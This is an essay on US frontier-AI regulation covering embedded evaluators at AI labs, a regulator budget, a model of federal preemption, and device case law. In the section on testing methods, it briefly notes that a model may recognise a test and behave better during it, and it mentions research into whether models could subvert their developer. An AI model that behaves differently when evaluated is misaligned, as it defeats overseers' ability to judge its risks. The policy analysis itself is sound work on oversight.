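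Fines can also change the behavior of companies that never pay one. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution at more than 200 American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds. Most of the drop came from other mills, which had apparently concluded that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

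Regulators did not fine mills at random, so this evidence is weaker than that from the inspection trials. It still suggests that the first real penalty against an AI developer could matter well beyond the company that pays it. Perhaps ten companies would be following the case, and their lawyers would read the judgment the same day.

The mills measure their own discharges and report them regularly, so a regulator can find most violations by reading the reports. Workplace inspectors look for known hazards, such as a missing guard on a machine. An AI regulator has few comparable measurements or known hazards to check for, and the harms it most wants to prevent may never have happened. Counting those harms, as researchers counted injuries, would not be a sensible way to judge its work.

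### Where AI differs

The small number of AI developers is an advantage for a regulator. NHTSA's defects office watched every make of car in the country with 41 people, while an AI office of that size could assign four people to each of ten developers. Its staff could get to know every company's models and safety team well.

Each company also matters more in AI. Closing one of the 95 American reactors removes about 1 percent of them, but suspending one of the few leading AI models could disrupt millions of users and give its developer a strong case to take to the White House. Boeing has had similar influence over the FAA, and the government buys from both Boeing and the AI companies.

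Pay is a larger problem in AI than in aviation. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on preparing governments for advanced AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) note that private pay can exceed government salaries "by orders of magnitude". The British government has made hiring researchers from frontier labs a formal performance target for its AI Security Institute. The United States could do the same, but it would need to exempt these hires from its ordinary pay scale.

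The riskiest use of a model may also happen before customers see it. Developers use new models in-house to write code and run experiments, sometimes for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behavior and has begun working inside developers, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It is still hard to dispute, because testing a product on sale cannot reveal how a company is using a different model internally.

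Testing methods are immature even when an evaluator has access. A model may recognize a test and behave better during it, and evaluators have no reliable way to rule this out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to estimate how quickly the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's best guess was about twice the earlier rate, but that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. If a law imposed new duties on any developer whose rate of progress had doubled, a judge would have trouble deciding whether it applied to Anthropic.

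Models also change faster than agencies write rules. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete it if the model succeeds half the time. If the trend holds, task length would grow about threefold in the 180 days (about 5.9 months) that the FRONTIER Act allows for writing rules, since 2^(5.9/3.6) ≈ 3.1. It would grow 32-fold over the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay and about a thousandfold over the three years that EPA has to evaluate a chemical, though the trend is not a reliable guide that far out.

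A well-designed rule can keep working as models improve, and a model's ability to complete longer tasks is not a direct measure of its danger. Rules that rely on a fixed number go out of date most easily. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, or write rules that take effect only when models reach a specified capability. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds, which officials could not lower, would not have solved the problem of leading models that cost little to train.

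### Evaluators inside the companies

Several developers have started to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 as a first step toward slowing AI development. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees and would check a company's models and how it trains and uses them.

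Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent because some regulators station examiners inside large banks. That precedent is mixed, since the OCC was supervising Wells Fargo throughout its sham-accounts scandal. Close access also did little to help the resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

METR's work at Anthropic is the best early test of the idea. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six evaluators equipment and office space. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders would have struggled to reach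 that conclusion from the public report alone.

They would also have difficulty checking it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR could at least tell readers that evidence was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it. Federal officials with legal access could have read the redacted evidence, although the FTC's experience with Facebook suggests they might not have acted on it.

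Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR discloses the social ties and says that it shares a research center with some lab employees. The objection about authority is the strongest, because more staff or stricter conflict rules would not fix it. A company that has welcomed evaluators can still ask them to leave when a finding threatens a major release.

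OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On November 16 it signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but notes that they get less access than chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

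How to pay evaluators is also unsettled. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat experiment gives good reason to take the company's stated preference for pooled funding seriously. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

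In November Amodei proposed making the arrangement compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace of progress across the industry. Government agencies or organizations they license would do the testing. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could block public releases and internal training or use if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined process for those decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

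This would go further than the FRONTIER Act, which lets the government suspend a model only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Amodei's company, Anthropic, has already started paying for embedded evaluation, so a mandate might cost it less than it costs its rivals. But his main argument doesn't depend on his motives. Voluntary access can't protect the public from a company that refuses to give it, and a single such company could cause a disaster.

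A mandate would also have to cover what happens after an evaluator finds something. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. Boeing's authorized engineers raised the right questions about MCAS but got only minor changes. Congress could require embedded evaluators to report serious concerns directly to the government, even when no rule forbids what the developer is doing.

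### A rough budget

The precedents and the first embedded evaluations allow a rough estimate of what a federal AI regulator would need. Suppose it oversees ten developers and does most of the checking itself:

| Work | Staff |
|---|---|
| Six evaluators inside each of ten developers | 60 |
| Model testing and research into better tests | 60 |
| Writing rules, licensing auditors and reading reports | 30 |
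| Investigations and legal work | 20 |
| Security, computing and administration | 30 |
| **Total** | **200** |

Six evaluators per developer is a modest number, roughly the size of METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year, on essentially one question. Apollo's pilot will take about two person-years to examine four claims about whether OpenAI's models could subvert their developer. Six full-time evaluators at each company could therefore complete about three studies the size of Apollo's per year.

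The accounting board and the NRC each budget about $440,000 per employee, counting offices, travel and contractors. At that rate, 200 people would cost $88 million a year. Another $30 million or so for computing and higher pay for researchers would bring the total to about $120 million, or twelve times CAISI's budget.

The budgets and staffing of other agencies suggest that this estimate is the right order of magnitude. The British institute spends roughly $80 million a year and has no enforcement duties. The EU's AI Office, which enforces European rules on general-purpose models, had about 125 staff in 2025, though many of them worked on research and industrial policy. The NRC has about 24 employees per reactor, and the same ratio would require 240 people for ten developers. But a developer is not much like a reactor, and the number needed could easily be half or double the estimate. If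 licensed private auditors supplied the teams inside companies, the government might need only 140 people.

The industry could easily pay for the regulator. Split among ten developers, the estimated cost of $120 million a year would be $12 million each, or 0.024 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Together that is at least $400 million a year, more than three times the regulator's estimated cost.

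Hiring would be harder. The regulator would want about 120 people who can test models or judge a developer's controls, and the private auditors it licensed would recruit from the same small group. EPA and the NRC were slow to use the special hiring powers Congress gave them, so the regulator would need both permission to pay more and managers who can recruit.

### Building the capacity early

Winter and Bullock argue for starting now because of these delays. They would postpone strict rules on AI development, since officials often misjudge where a technology is heading. But they would immediately build the staff, testing methods and information channels that a regulator would need. Their proposals include whistleblower protections and a "reserve corps" of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. They also favor reporting requirements like those the Biden administration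 proposed, under which about five companies would have had to email the Commerce Department every few months.

They think almost any realistic spending on this is worthwhile, even if there is a 95 percent chance that it achieves nothing. A $120 million office with a 5 percent chance of helping in a given year would break even if its help was worth $2.4 billion, which is the value of saving about 185 people at $13 million a life. The calculation leaves out compliance costs and the harm that a misguided regulator could do, but a serious AI-assisted attack could do far more than $2.4 billion in damage.

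One objection is that a government with a capable AI regulator will be tempted to overuse it. Winter and Bullock take this seriously enough to leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals, citing a dispute in which, in their view, the Pentagon abused its authority to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. But the government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 even though its regulatory capacity was weak. Officials with better tests and a clear procedure might have chosen a narrower remedy, or could at least have explained the one they chose.

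Another objection from the precedents is that expertise may not last until the government needs it. The CFPB lost about 40 percent of its staff in 18 months. An office that Congress builds in 2027 could have lost half its staff by the time a dangerous model appears. Regular duties, such as testing every major model and publishing the results, would make a decline easier to notice and give specialists a reason to stay. Some of the expertise would also survive a hostile administration, because evaluators who leave the federal government can work for private auditors or states.

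## How enforcement quality changes the case for preemption

States could use those evaluators only if Congress had left them rules to enforce. If federal enforcement lapses, state rules still apply under a federal floor, but under a federal ceiling nobody enforces any safety rules. The case for a ceiling therefore depends on how reliable federal enforcement is and how much the states would achieve without it.

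### A model of floors and ceilings

A simple model shows how these factors combine. All its inputs are assumptions, and none comes from data on AI.

Suppose that each year, active federal enforcement has a 20 percent chance of lapsing and lapsed enforcement has a 30 percent chance of recovering. In the long run, enforcement is active 60 percent of the time (0.3 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3)). An active period lasts five years on average, and a lapse lasts a little over three.

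Suppose also that active federal enforcement cuts the risk from frontier models by 50 percent, and that state rules cut the remaining risk by 20 percent. When both are working, federal enforcement reduces 100 units of risk to 50, and state rules reduce those 50 to 40.

| | Cut in risk while federal enforcement is active | Cut in risk during a lapse | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 50% | 0% | 30% |
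| Floor | 60% | 20% | 44% |

State law adds 14 percentage points of risk reduction on average. It would add 10 if federal enforcement never lapsed and 20 if it was never active. A ceiling would match the floor only if uniformity made active federal enforcement cut risk by about 73 percent instead of 50 (0.6 × 73.3 ≈ 44). If federal enforcement was active less than a third of the time, a ceiling could not match the floor even if active enforcement eliminated all risk.

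A ceiling still does better here than no federal law, which would leave only the states' 20 percent. This matters because a bill might not pass without one. On these assumptions, a legislator who could get only a ceiling should accept it if federal enforcement would be active more than 40 percent of the time. A ceiling would add 10 points to what the states achieve, and a floor would add 24. If the ceiling was certain to pass, holding out for a floor would therefore make sense only if the floor had a better than 42 percent chance of passing.

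### Where the model could mislead

Lapses in federal enforcement account for less of the floor's 14-point advantage than the argument for a floor suggests. Ten points would remain if the federal regulator never lapsed, because the model assumes that state rules catch risks the federal ones miss. If state rules repeated the federal ones, they would add nothing while federal enforcement was active, and the advantage would shrink to 8 points, all from lapses.

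The 20 percent assumed for the states may also be too high, because no state has publicly enforced its frontier law. If state rules cut only 5 percent of the remaining risk, the floor's advantage would be 3.5 points. Uniformity could offset that by raising the federal effect from 50 percent to about 56 percent, which seems achievable.

The assumed lapses are probably too frequent and too complete, since only the consumer bureau came close to stopping work. But cutting the yearly chance of a lapse from 20 percent to 5 percent would reduce the floor's advantage only from 14 points to about 11. The states' effectiveness affects the result more than the lapse rate does.

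Duplicate rules also cost developers money. If the cost were $100 million a year, an illustrative figure, the floor's extra 14 points would be worth it only if unregulated frontier AI would cause at least $714 million in expected harm a year. A 7 percent yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster equals $700 million, just under that threshold.

Distraction may matter more, because the people who fill in state forms may also be the ones who test models. But under the original assumptions, distraction would have to reduce the federal effect from 50 percent to 21 percent to cancel the floor's advantage. If the states cut only 5 percent of the remaining risk, a fall to 44 percent would cancel it.

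Some state rules may be poor. Colorado's 2024 law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending drew so much criticism that the governor who signed it asked Congress to override it. The state delayed the law, then replaced it with a less demanding one, which shows that a state can correct its own mistakes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of frontier AI rules, finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice have become law. This makes state rules less likely to do harm, but also less likely to reduce risk by much.

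Federal and state enforcement may also fail together. A recession cuts state budgets, and states may depend on federal test results that stop arriving. A hostile administration can also attack state laws directly. In April 2026, xAI sued Colorado over its AI law; the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The floor would cut risk by an average of 40 percent if the states lost half their effect during federal lapses, and by 36 percent if they lost all of it.

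However, some states step up enforcement when federal agencies pull back, as New York did after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped its cases. A clear savings clause would help these states too, because Congress can authorize state laws that courts would otherwise strike down for burdening interstate commerce. The clause would not protect a state law that violated the First Amendment.

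### How courts weigh federal scrutiny

In preemption cases, the Supreme Court already considers how closely a federal agency has examined a product. The 1976 medical device law bars states from imposing requirements "different from" the federal ones. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) considers this broad clause proportionate to the very detailed federal regulation behind it. Yet the Court has held that the clause allows some lawsuits and blocks others.

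Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 when her Medtronic pacemaker failed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed its sale after finding it substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Such a review took about 20 hours on average, compared with about 1,200 for a full safety review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her state-law suit against Medtronic go ahead, partly because the FDA had reviewed the pacemaker for equivalence, not safety.

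A Medtronic catheter injured Charles Riegel when it burst in his artery. The FDA had fully reviewed the catheter, and Medtronic could not make design changes that affected safety without the agency's permission. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that the federal medical device law blocked Riegel's suit under state law.

*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned a drug, not a device, so the clause did not apply. Diana Levine, of Vermont, lost her forearm to gangrene after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The drug's FDA-approved label warned of the danger but did not forbid the injection method used. The Court ruled 6 to 3 for Levine, noting that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that lawsuits can uncover hazards the agency doesn't know about. It also gave no weight to the FDA's 2006 claim that its labeling decisions preempted such suits.

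Some AI reviews are already substantial by this standard. METR's study of Anthropic took about 1,100 hours, close to the FDA's average for a high-risk device, though it covered only one question. But METR is a private body and approved nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private auditor would judge a developer's controls, and the developer could keep changing its models afterward. This arrangement looks less like the federal approval that protected Medtronic in *Riegel*, so a court would probably let an injured person sue.

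The rulings do not solve the problem of lapses in enforcement, however. In *Riegel*, the Court considered what kind of review the device had gone through, not whether the FDA was still monitoring it. *Riegel* would block the same suits even if the agency lost half its inspectors. If Congress wants preemption to end when enforcement does, it will have to write that into the law.

### The case for one national standard

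A developer trains one model for the whole country, so one state's requirement can change the product everywhere. The White House framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with foreign policy and national security implications, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. This argument for preemption is strongest when state requirements conflict. For example, one state might require developers to publish their tests of models for biological weapons risks, while another might ban publication because it could help attackers.

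The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has made a fuller case for preemption. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending nationwide, including over 130 in New York. He argued that small companies struggle most with conflicting rules, that one or two large states can end up setting national policy, and that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. Thierer would give the Commerce Department's testing center responsibility for frontier models, along with more authority and money.

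The argument about intelligence is a good one, since a state examiner may not know which biological threats worry the federal government most. But federal officials could use the same intelligence if federal law set only a minimum standard that states could exceed. The number of bills is a less persuasive argument, because most bills never pass. The burden on small companies is also a weak objection to the frontier laws, whose main duties fall on large developers.

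Obernolte presents his bill as a way to give developers "clear rules of the road". Suhas Subramanyam, one of his Democratic cosponsors, is more practical in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, calling the bill imperfect but saying the country needs one that "can actually pass this Congress". In the model, this is the argument that a 30 percent cut is better than a 20 percent cut, and it depends on the federal regulator starting work.

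Some supporters of preemption also want stronger federal rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) praises the framework but notes that it contains no transparency or testing requirements for frontier developers and no whistleblower protections. The paper calls for Congress to set national transparency and disclosure rules soon.

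A Senate proposal would go further. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of some unsafe models. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. A power to block releases could make active enforcement considerably more effective, perhaps enough to justify a federal ceiling on state rules. But it would not help during a lapse in enforcement, because officials would not use it.

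### The case for narrow or gradual preemption

Bullock would preempt only the kinds of state law that Congress replaces. A federal law protecting AI whistleblowers, for example, would displace only state AI whistleblower laws. He points to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but left alone their laws on lost luggage and airport zoning. Congress could draw that line because it had decades of experience with air travel, but it has very little experience with frontier AI.

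He also favors short time limits. He wrote in November 2025 that even three years may be too long, because ChatGPT had not been available three years earlier. He suggests that two years might work for narrow categories of law.

In exchange for preemption, Bullock wants a strong federal system with broad rulemaking power and a clear way to make developers fix problems. He worried most about the laws that the June draft would have prevented states from passing from 2027 to 2029, when the risks may be greater and easier to see. States pass AI laws much more easily than Congress does, so the country might have been stuck with a framework designed in 2026. But in discussing that draft, he wrote that swapping state rules on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for robust federal ones would be "a very reasonable compromise".

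The July bill came close to that exchange. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) limits preemption to the same three subjects. It might leave room for a state to ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as an early version of New York's bill would have done, provided the state did not require outside approval first. The exchange would be fair while the Commerce Department enforced its side. But the preemption section, unlike the June draft's, has no end date, so the states would still be bound if the department stopped enforcing.

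Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, think the case for federal rules is strongest for model development, but they want Congress to proceed gradually. They say preemption tends to work best after state laws have begun to conflict but before they become entrenched. Congress can move quickly when it needs to. In 2016, less than a month after Vermont's law on labeling genetically modified food took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that replaced it. Fu and Phillips-Robins also warn companies that a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck, a complaint critics make about the FDA and the NRC.

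Their history is reassuring about the risks of waiting, but Vermont may be a poor guide to AI. There, a broad expert consensus held that the food posed no added risk, and the industry wanted one rule. Congress has tried repeatedly since 2025 to preempt state AI laws and failed each time. It might be slow to override a harmful state law, and just as slow to repeal preemption after federal enforcement lapsed.

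### The case for a floor

Consumer groups doubt that the federal government would enforce its own rules if it preempted state law. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America wants more money for both federal and state enforcement. In *Quick React*, Winters (2026) complains that the administration has done "nothing but cut and hamstring" consumer protection agencies while asking states to give up their own rules. The consumer bureau's record since 2025 gives this argument considerable support, although a later administration could rebuild what this one has cut.

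The White House's main argument for preemption is that AI has interstate and national security effects. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* replies that these effects are reasons for Congress to regulate AI, not to stop the states from doing so. It also doubts that states could rely on their general laws, which the framework would preserve. Companies say those laws make AI-specific rules unnecessary, then argue in court that the same laws do not apply to their products. In lawsuits over suicides, for instance, chatbot developers have argued that a chatbot is a service and therefore outside product liability law.

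Some state officials take a middle position. *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, treats laws like SB 53 as temporary measures that a similar federal law could replace. Its author, David Beier, would keep traditional lawsuits for negligence and fraud. He wrote in a personal capacity, but is a member of California's Little Hoover Commission, which reviews how the state government works. Several governors have also worried about a patchwork of laws, including New York's Kathy Hochul, who nevertheless signed the RAISE Act three months after voicing that concern.

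Support for state power doesn't follow party lines. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" in response to the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Jung also quotes Anthropic as asking for narrow preemption, "with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority".

During a federal lapse, a floor would help people in every state only if some state enforced a strong law and developers followed it nationwide. Most states have no frontier AI law, so someone in Ohio might depend on California's rules for protection. Thierer objects to large states having this influence, but a floor would need it to be useful nationwide during a lapse.

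### Tying preemption to performance

Congress could make a ceiling depend on how well the federal government enforces its rules. In the model, a ceiling that lifted at the start of every lapse in federal enforcement and returned at the end would cut risk by 38 percent on average, compared with 30 percent for a permanent ceiling. The reduction would be about 36 percent if states needed a year to restart their programs each time, and about 34 percent if they needed two. Such delays are likely, because a state with nothing to enforce has little reason to keep specialists.

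A sunset is the simplest version, since preemption ends on a fixed date without anyone having to prove that the regulator failed. But if preemption lasts three years from the day the president signs the bill, it covers the years when a new office is least likely to be enforcing its rules. In the model, if enforcement starts out inactive, the chance that it is active is zero in the first year, 30 percent in the second and 45 percent in the third. The federal law would then cut risk by an average of only 12.5 percent over those years, less than the states would achieve without it.

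Companies could also lobby to extend the preemption. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. The June AI draft would have made an extension harder to resist because the federal testing center's powers would have expired on the same date as the preemption. A member who opposed more preemption would also have had to vote against continuing the audits. Congress could avoid this by setting an expiration date only for the preemption.

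Congress could also start preemption only when the federal rules are in force. State laws would then still apply while the new office hired staff. But an administration that disliked state laws could quickly issue a weak rule to preempt them. Supporters of state laws could sue to delay a good federal rule. Congress could instead wait until licensed auditors had fully assessed every very large developer and the government had published its response to each report. This condition would be harder to fake, though officials could still license lenient auditors.

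It would be safer for the statute to tie preemption to a list of public facts that a judge could check than to let GAO decide when the federal system is working. The FRONTIER Act already assigns GAO a yearly report on the market for auditors, but letting GAO trigger preemption would probably face the same objection as the law in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). The Supreme Court struck down that law, which let the head of GAO trigger automatic budget cuts, because Congress can remove that official.

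State power could also return automatically when the regulator misses a deadline, as it did when EPA was late under the 2016 chemicals law. An agency can avoid this by rushing out poor work or by delaying the event that starts the deadline period. President Trump's December 2025 order gave the Federal Communications Commission 90 days to begin considering a federal AI disclosure standard, starting when the Commerce Department published a list of burdensome state laws. Jung reports that Commerce missed its own March deadline for the list and still had not published it in late June, so the commission's 90 days had not begun. Congress should count deadlines from the date of enactment and repeat them every year, for example by requiring the office to answer each audit report within 90 days.

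A funding trigger would restore state power if the regulator's budget fell below an amount set by Congress, such as $100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. But an administration could spend the money on promoting AI exports, or accept it and leave the staff idle, as happened at the consumer bureau. The trigger should therefore depend on money spent on examinations and the number completed, though a regulator could still reach the required number by choosing easy examinations. Members of Congress who opposed preemption might also cut the budget on purpose to restore state power.

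States could also enforce the federal rules. Developers would still have a single standard, and a state with good lawyers could act if federal enforcement lapsed. The FRONTIER Act allows this but leaves federal officials ways to block the states. Congress could prevent that by giving states the power directly in the statute and letting them object to a federal settlement in court. Federal officials could still weaken the rule itself, leaving states little to enforce.

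A state could instead ask for permission to go further than the federal standard. In 1967 Congress overrode state limits on car emissions but let California, which already had its own, apply for a waiver. The federal government can revoke such a waiver, however. The first Trump administration withdrew one in 2019, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and in 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked several others. A state AI office would struggle to recruit specialists if it might lose its authority after each election.

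If a federal regulator stops enforcing its rules, the right to sue is the protection least likely to be weakened, because victims don't need an official's permission to use it. Preserving that right has support in both parties. The June draft spared common-law remedies, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. A draft from Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn would have let states hold developers liable for defective or unreasonably dangerous systems, according to PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal ‘Framework’* (2026).

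Companies would still look for ways to defeat state lawsuits. A developer could argue that passing a federal audit proves it was careful, or that a verdict against it would conflict with the auditor's judgment that a model's benefits outweigh its risks. The FRONTIER Act provides that nothing "in this section" affects generally applicable state laws, so a developer could argue that another section preempts a lawsuit by implication. Congress could close that gap by extending the protection to the whole act.

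Lawsuits also come after the harm, and the harm may be larger than the company can pay. A developer worth $500 billion could not fully compensate the victims of a $2 trillion disaster. Victims would need evidence, and the July bill exempts the auditors' full reports from public records requests, so victims would have to ask a judge to order the developer to hand over the reports.
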